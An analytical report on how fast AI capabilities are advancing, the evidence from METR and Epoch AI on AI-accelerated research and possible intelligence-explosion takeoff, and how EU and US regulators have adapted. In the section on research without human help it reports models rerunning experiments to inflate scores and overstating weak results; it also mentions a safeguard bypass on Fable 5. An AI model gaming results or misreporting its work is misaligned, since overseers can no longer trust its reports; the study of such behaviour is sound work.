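- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible. Both would make Mythos Preview a one-off step, since a company cannot keep increasing its spending on computing power at an exceptional rate. The other two would mean that progress is accelerating. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

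METR's time horizon measure could not settle whether a jump had occurred. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, the limit of the test's reliable range. METR said its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that results in this range were not reliable enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. Todd had used Anthropic's index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than the test's longest task, one that took a person 30 hours.

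Even below 16 hours, a step of this size is hard to detect. METR (2026) put the usual error in measured horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, five months of extra progress multiplies it by 2.4, barely more than the error. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because errors in the tasks affect both. Horizons also vary by type of work. They are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, so a step in one field may not appear in another.

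Later evidence fits a one-off step better than an acceleration. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above trend, and Claude Fable 5, in June, was 0.5 points above. That same month, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR (2026) found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

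The disclosure was also somewhat sudden, though only for people outside a small group. Some of Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview before the April announcement, and the public got a model of the same class two months after it. By then, Epoch AI's trend had reached that level of capability.

### The scores of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, against a previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the rise notable and above the earlier trend, but add that it is "just one data point". The trend line stood at about 168 that day, so the score was about 6 points above it, nearly three times the largest deviation among the 13 earlier record holders.

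There are reasons not to read too much into this. Based on the old trend, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next leading model's score ran from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 was at the edge of that range. The range is wide partly because the scores themselves are uncertain. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's earlier analysis and 169 in November. Epoch AI changed how it calculates scores in between, but this moved stronger models' scores by only about 1 point on average.

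No model released between June and the end of August beat Claude Fable 5, so by September 1 the best score was almost 3 points below the trend line. Part of the autumn's rise therefore made up that gap. AI Impacts' formula measures from the last record, which gives a smaller step than measuring from the trend line does. The gain of 5 points over GPT-6 Astra would normally have taken a little over four months but took one or two, so the step equals two to three months of progress at the usual rate.

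OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later in November. Because two companies reached the same level within weeks, a fluke in one model's score is less likely. The whole field could be speeding up, although both companies may also have improved on the same benchmarks. From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice as fast as the trend, but measuring from just before a lull to a peak tends to exaggerate how quickly the next record will arrive. The case for a second acceleration will be much stronger if the next few releases are also well above the old trend line.

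Judging by Hong's tests, neither model had crossed the practical threshold of replacing an employee. There is some evidence of a step on other tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, from the same November release, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model.

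METR made those observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. At 14 points a year, the trend rises by almost 2 points in that time. Anthropic and its evaluators therefore already knew about some of what looked like a jump to the public in November.

### What a five-month step means for an institution

Five months of progress is far below AI Impacts' threshold. A step would have to equal ten years of progress, 24 times as much, to count even as substantial, and no step in the ECI record comes close to that. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, more than the 120 that separate Claude Fable 5.2 from StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023 that scored 54.

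But the scale suits historians, who compare steps with centuries of earlier progress, whereas a regulator has to compare them with the time it needs to adapt. Suppose it needs a year to put new rules into effect. Steady progress will make AI 14 points more capable in that time. If a 6-point step also occurs during that year, AI will gain 20 points, as much as it would in 17 months of steady progress.

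How much this matters depends on how far behind the regulator already is. The invented regulator in the earlier example has about 5 points to spare when capability rises by 14 points a year, so a 6-point step would push it past its limit for about four months.

The acceleration of 2024 would have been harder on this regulator than any single step since. With progress at 6 points a year, its gap would have settled at about 9 points. The rise to 14 points a year adds more than 11 points to that. This extra gap remains for as long as progress continues at the faster rate, whereas the extra gap from a single step halves every year.

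## Whether automated AI research will speed progress abruptly

Companies now use AI to do AI research, which could raise the rate of progress and keep raising it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An abrupt takeoff could happen this way even if no single model was far above the trend.

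The modern argument has four premises:

1. AI raises the amount of research that a company gets done.
2. More research makes AI more capable.
3. Improvements do not become harder to find so quickly that the process loses strength.
4. Computing power (compute) and slow experiments do not hold it back.

The first two premises are enough to make progress faster. An abrupt takeoff requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, which happens only if the other two premises also hold.

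### When a feedback loop runs away

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, model a company whose AI does all of its AI research and improves only its software, with no new chips. The results depend heavily on *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times the software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

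In a simplified version, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes is therefore

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2

If *r* is above 1, the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the AI's output, so the doublings come faster and faster. If *r* is below 1, they come more and more slowly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

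| Case | Growth in research needed | Growth in research per month | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.5 | 1.59 times | 2 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 |
| *r* = 0.75 | 2.52 times | 2 times | 12, 15, 19, 24 |
| *r* = 1.5, with experiments limited by compute | 1.59 times | 1.41 times | 12, 13.5, 15, 17 |

In the first case, the formula implies an infinite number of doublings in less than five years, but real software would hit some limit first. In the second case, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

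The last row has the same *r* as the first, but research now depends equally on labour and on experiments, and the company has a fixed number of chips for experiments. Doubling the labour then multiplies research output by only the square root of 2, so *r* has to exceed 2 for the loop to run away. Buying more chips would help, and so would software that reduced the computation each experiment needs.

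Davidson and Houlden's model has three other inputs. One is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Another is how much output researchers lose by working in parallel, since a thousand copies of an AI usually get less done than one copy working a thousand times as fast. The third is how much progress speeds up when the company first hands its research to AI. A large initial speed-up could suddenly raise the rate of progress even if *r* is below 1 and the rise later fades.

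### Who expects an abrupt takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the view that automated AI research will speed progress abruptly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he looked for evidence in human evolution. The human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans built cities and rockets. He concluded that modest improvements to a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that an AI able to improve itself could advance very quickly.

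In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano disputes the comparison with human evolution. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve abruptly once selection began to favour it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to arrive before AI that is great at it. If so, progress would speed up noticeably for some time before becoming explosive.

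Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion even without more chips. Their case depends more on measured returns to research than on evolution, so data could in principle settle it.

Others stress bottlenecks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits the speed of innovation, because developers need to learn from real use, which takes time. A similar limit applies inside a company. If AI speeds up 90% of the research work a hundredfold while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast.

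But a bottleneck that restrains progress for years could also make progress more abrupt once it is removed. If AI learned to do that last 10% of the work as fast as the rest, the speed-up would jump from nine times to a hundred. Christiano's reasoning suggests that AI would take over the remaining work bit by bit, which would make the increase more gradual, though how gradual depends on which tasks are automated last.

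### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides direct, small-scale evidence for the first premise. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from about four months of AI progress, but the study covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

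The second premise is harder to test from outside because companies keep data on their research private. METR therefore sent staff into Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

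METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the project judged the figure to be two.

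Part of the evidence is public, but Anthropic's version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

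The ratio depends on how it is calculated. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models hard to measure.

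Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. But the unreleased models in METR's data continue along a steeper line, which is a good reason to think that Anthropic's rate of progress has increased and that the recent gains are not just a jump.

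### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress does not by itself show that a feedback loop has begun. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration in the next year.

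AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica notes that METR had only limited access to the company's systems and unreleased models. METR found that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

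METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. The second pressure would affect any evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that the speed-up from AI is close to twofold. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The public and private versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have assumed a much smaller effect.

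The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but a very similar one in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were not yet good enough.

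If this is right, Anthropic is now progressing at a faster but steady rate, and METR has attributed too much of the change to AI. It would also explain why the ratio is lower for all developers combined. But METR saw internal evidence about causes that the blogger could not see, and the public data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's result would imply if AI caused most of the speed-up. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She reasons as follows:

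1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If only the software side has sped up, it must be advancing about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.
2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
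3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. To maintain the new pace after several months, the speed-up in labour must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra uses a tenfold speed-up to mean that each researcher would do everything ten times faster, as if they had ten days for every calendar day, so a company could not get the same effect by hiring ten times as many people.

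She then considers a feedback loop in which better models speed up researchers more, and the researchers produce the next models sooner. What she calls a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The extrapolation depends on METR's estimate being roughly right and on AI being the main cause of the estimated gains. It assumes that those gains will keep compounding and that neither harder problems nor a shortage of compute will cancel them out. It also extends a trend in well-specified tasks to all the work of building better AI.

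The starting figure makes a large difference. With the ratio of 1.4 for all developers, software would have to advance about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. The labour speed-up would be around threefold before correcting for harder ideas, compared with six- to ninefold for a doubling.

Cotra's arithmetic also shows how strongly compute can limit progress. The speed-up in labour would have to reach 30 to 49 times, again before the correction, to double the rate of progress again, to four times the original. That is about five times the speed-up needed for the first doubling. Such an increase is conceivable if the speed-up really has gone from very little to ten times in about a year, but claiming it would be a far stronger claim than saying that progress has doubled.

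Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early that year, predicted that AI companies' research speed would double around the start of 2028. If METR's estimate is correct, the doubling came more than a year earlier than forecast. These errors are a reason to take a rapid scenario seriously, though they provide little evidence about whether the loop will continue to strengthen.

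### Research without human help

In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, two models did poorly at research when they had to do all of it themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked the models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for experiments.

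GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The figure would be 35% on a generous assessment, but Sol's method made training much slower, and most of the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for that. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The models' reports were misleading as well. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company would have to pay people to check such work, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

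Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in their training data but still did not fully match the human method, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast and say the recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a less rigid test. They took the central questions of two unpublished studies that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus GPU credit. The researchers who wrote those studies then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

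The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

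Two studies are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models also fell below the target on a new benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems.

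These failures are compatible with METR's finding. At Anthropic, people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, while AI speeds up much of the work in between. The agents that failed had to choose the questions and notice failed approaches themselves. In terms of the four premises, the tests suggest that AI raises research output a great deal but cannot yet sustain the loop without people. Human judgment remains a bottleneck, but the tests cannot show for how long, because they used models older than the best ones of November 2026.

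The best-supported conclusion is that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, probably with help from AI. It is unclear whether progress is still accelerating. METR's slope ratio compares two straight lines, so even a perfectly accurate ratio would not answer that question. The evidence neither shows that an abrupt takeoff is under way nor rules one out.

### Why a rising rate is harder to follow

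Most models of evolution in a changing environment assume a constant speed. Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, extended the model that Chevin and colleagues had used for the critical rate to an environment that speeds up or slows down. In their model

environmental change so far = total change × (fraction of time elapsed)^α

When α is 1, the speed is constant. When α is 2, change accelerates, so only a quarter of it happens in the first half of the period, and the final speed is twice the average. When α is 0.5, change starts very fast and slows down. The total change and the average speed are the same in every case.

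Populations tolerated a lower average rate of change when change accelerated than when its rate was constant. Accelerating change is fastest at the end, when it can exceed the critical rate even if the average is well below it. More heritable variation or stronger plasticity allowed the populations to withstand faster change.

When the environments changed at the same average speed, slowing change was the most dangerous because its fastest period came at the very beginning. When they had the same maximum speed instead, populations in the slowing environment were the least likely to die out. The danger therefore comes from a burst of fast change at any point, rather than from acceleration itself. Under accelerating change, the burst comes last and extinctions tended to come later, so a population could follow an easy trend for most of the period and still die out.

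Nobody knows how much AI will change in total or when that change will end, so an average over past years is a poor guide to the speed an institution will have to handle. The invented regulator from earlier, for example, halves its gap every year, tolerates a gap of 25 ECI points, and can handle progress of up to about 17 points a year. If progress stays at 14 points a year, its gap stays at 20 points.

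Suppose instead that the rate starts at 14 and keeps rising by 3 points a year. After about 13 months, progress is faster than the regulator can follow, but the regulator's gap does not reach 25 until 14 months later. During those 14 months, the regulator is still within its limit and is revising its rules faster than ever, but it is already certain to fail unless progress slows or the regulator learns to adapt faster.

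The regulator would need to improve its speed of correction only once if the rate of progress were constant, because its gap would then settle. A rising rate would keep the gap from settling and eventually make any fixed speed of correction too slow. After five years, progress would reach 29 points a year, and the regulator would have to halve its gap about every seven months to stay within its limit.

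## How fast laws and regulators adapt

The dates on laws and government orders show that institutions adapt at very different speeds. The European Union took 32 months after ChatGPT's release to impose duties on the makers of such models. In June 2026, the United States cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The draft sorted AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most other uses alone. A model that can write a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program has no single use, so it had no obvious place in this scheme.

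OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, in November 2022. Its rapid spread surprised European policymakers, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Still, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position in December 2022 that would have put some requirements on general-purpose AI. But it left those requirements to secondary rules, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023).

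Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reports that the new systems led European Parliament committees to reconsider and postpone a vote on the Act planned for April 26, 2023. Parliament adopted its position in June and reached a political agreement with the Council on December 9, as Radel-Cormann (2024) records in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The negotiators kept the original classification of AI systems by use and added separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of the most capable models have further duties.

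The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaching those duties until August 2, 2026, 44 months after the release of ChatGPT.

The slow negotiations had one advantage. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) points out that legislators could add the new duties only because they had not yet finished the law. If these models had become popular after the Act passed, it might have done little to regulate them. A faster legislature would have passed a law that was out of date within months and then had to start again.

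Existing law covered part of the gap in the meantime. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. The authority objected that OpenAI had unlawfully collected personal data and did not check users' ages (*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, 2024). It could act quickly because privacy law already gave it the power, but that law let it require better handling of data, not tests for dangerous capabilities.

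### Postponing the high-risk rules

The AI Act describes what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them. The standards were not ready in time, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and on November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds that member states had been late to set up the authorities that would enforce it.

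The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to systems built into products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. In *AI Act implementation timeline*, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) expected the Act to take at least three years from publication to come fully into effect, and it will now take four.

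The delay gives companies another 12 to 16 months to bring out high-risk systems that may stay exempt from the rules for years. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. But the delay also spares companies from guessing how to comply before the standards exist, which the amendment's drafters feared would raise costs significantly.

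Software can reject job applicants unfairly even if it is far less capable than the best models, so the harm from this 16-month delay depends more on how many employers use such software than on how capable the best models are. At 14 ECI points a year, AI would gain about 19 points during the delay, but that gain is a poor measure of the harm.

Legislators also used the amendment to ban, from December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The original list of banned practices covered neither, and the amendment cites the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption as the reason for adding them. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026).

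The Centre for Future Generations had predicted that the AI Act would be hard to amend, but the amendment took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force. This is only modest evidence that the law can adapt quickly, because legislators had a fixed deadline and many companies wanted more time. A proposal to make the rules stricter for the same companies would probably have taken longer. The new ban is better evidence because it created a duty.

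Enforcement also takes time. The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which in 2026 was long enough for the leading model to change more than once.

### California and New York

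In February 2024, California legislators introduced SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a law on the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

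California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The yearly review helps the state notice outdated definitions sooner, but the legislature must still vote to change them, and the review doesn't speed up that decision.

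New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Borrowing from SB 53 saved New York some drafting, but the act will take effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports that could help legislators see when the law needs revising.

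### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The department now required a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

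According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials before the letter that researchers had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the model's hacking abilities. The government already had some experience with those safeguards because it had helped test them in the weeks before the model's release. Ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump had also signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on new models.

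The department acted fast by using an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. They do not have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments. The department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

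Neither power clearly applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

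The technical case for the order is also disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company says it saw a demonstration in which the bypass revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could detect them without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Mayer Brown, which criticises the order's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern.

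No other agency formally reviewed the order before it was issued. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Another agency might have asked whether Anthropic could tell foreign users from Americans, and would then have learned that the order would cut off Americans too.

The department reversed the order almost as quickly as it had issued it. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the requirement for both models. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. The order may therefore have improved security, though it is hard to say how much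 without knowing how serious the original flaw was.

It may also have influenced companies that never received a letter. On June 26, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. It called this a temporary step while officials worked out a repeatable process for future releases. The government obtained this staged release without a licence requirement or a new law.

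### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by the models, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, links the accord to developers' own calls to slow the pace and to a series of cybersecurity incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face for which OpenAI is being sued.

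The commitments had no deadlines at first. A government task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

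As of early December, none of these deadlines had passed. Even if every company meets them, the first result will be a signed contract with an auditor rather than a finished audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it.

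Negotiators could agree on the accord quickly because they skipped much of what slows a law down, such as defining which models it covers, setting fines and winning a vote in Congress. Companies can also leave the accord quickly, and those that never signed have no obligations under it.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. A House task force published principles and proposals for AI legislation in December 2024. Twenty-one months later, a short time for a legislature, no one had voted on them, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had made them obsolete, though he also blamed a lack of consensus.

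### Is government too slow?

The dates give these adaptation times:

| Response | Noticing | Deciding | Taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from the release of ChatGPT | 5 months, until Parliament postponed its vote | 7 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| California's SB 53, from the introduction of SB 1047 | Before the first bill | 20 months | 3 months | 23 months |
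| EU ban on AI-generated sexual images, from the proposed amendment | During the negotiations | 7 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, from its release | 4 months, with deciding | – | Immediate | 4 months |
| White House Accord, from signing | Before signing | Before signing | 3 months to the first deadlines | 3 months |
| US order on Fable 5, from its release | 3 days, with deciding | – | Same day | 3 days |

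The totals are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. For California and the accord, they leave out the time officials took to notice a problem. The cases are also all prominent ones. Including problems that governments noticed but never acted on would make the record look much worse.

Nobody has compiled an average time for issuing AI rules, most of which are too recent, but systematic figures exist for other fields. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office examined 58 safety standards that the federal workplace safety agency had issued since 1981. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. That agency has to meet unusually demanding legal requirements, so its average probably overstates how long AI rules would take.

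Many observers believe the pacing problem makes government structurally too slow for AI. McIntosh, in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this mismatch is the defining challenge of AI governance. The European duties support this view. If Europe took as long to regulate another surprise on the scale of ChatGPT, AI progressing at 14 points a year would gain 37 points in the meantime, about one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

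Others can point to June 2026 as evidence that government moves fast once a risk draws attention. The department took three days to cut off users' access to a leading AI model, less time than METR usually needs to measure a model's time horizon. Alarm also seems to have sped up the ban on sexual images, which legislators added during negotiations on another matter.

How fast a government acted depended mainly on whether it needed a new legal power. The Italian authority and the Commerce Department used powers they already had, and the White House relied on consent. Every new binding duty in the table took about a year or longer. An existing power can be used immediately but may fit the problem badly, as the military intelligence rule did.

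The table also shows that most of the time in the European process passed after the debate. Legislators reached agreement about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and 20 of the 32 months came afterwards. They spent some of that time finalising the text, and most of the rest was a grace period they had chosen. A shorter grace period would have brought the duties in sooner without rushing the debate. However, a start date is of little use if the standards and authorities are not ready, as the high-risk rules show.

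The harm a mistake does depends on the kind of response. The Commerce Department cut off too many people but was able to restore access within three weeks, although customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to find a replacement overnight. A mistake in the AI Act may last until the next amendment. The accord is the easiest to correct but also the easiest to ignore. An emergency order is therefore most useful when waiting could cause irreversible harm and officials are willing to withdraw the order. It is a poor substitute for a law because companies cannot prepare for rules they receive in a confidential letter on a Friday evening.

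### Do compute thresholds age badly?

A common recommendation is to write principles into law and leave the details to outside standards, because fixed technical limits go out of date. The AI Act uses both this approach and fixed technical limits, so the two can be compared.

The best-known threshold is based on the computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

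The limit's weakness is that the relationship between computation and capability keeps changing. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates by Epoch AI that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If both rates held for the three years after the political agreement of December 2023, the largest training runs would use 64 to 125 times as much computation as before, so many more models would exceed the limit. A model with abilities that once took 10^25 operations to train would need only a twenty-seventh as much, well below the limit.

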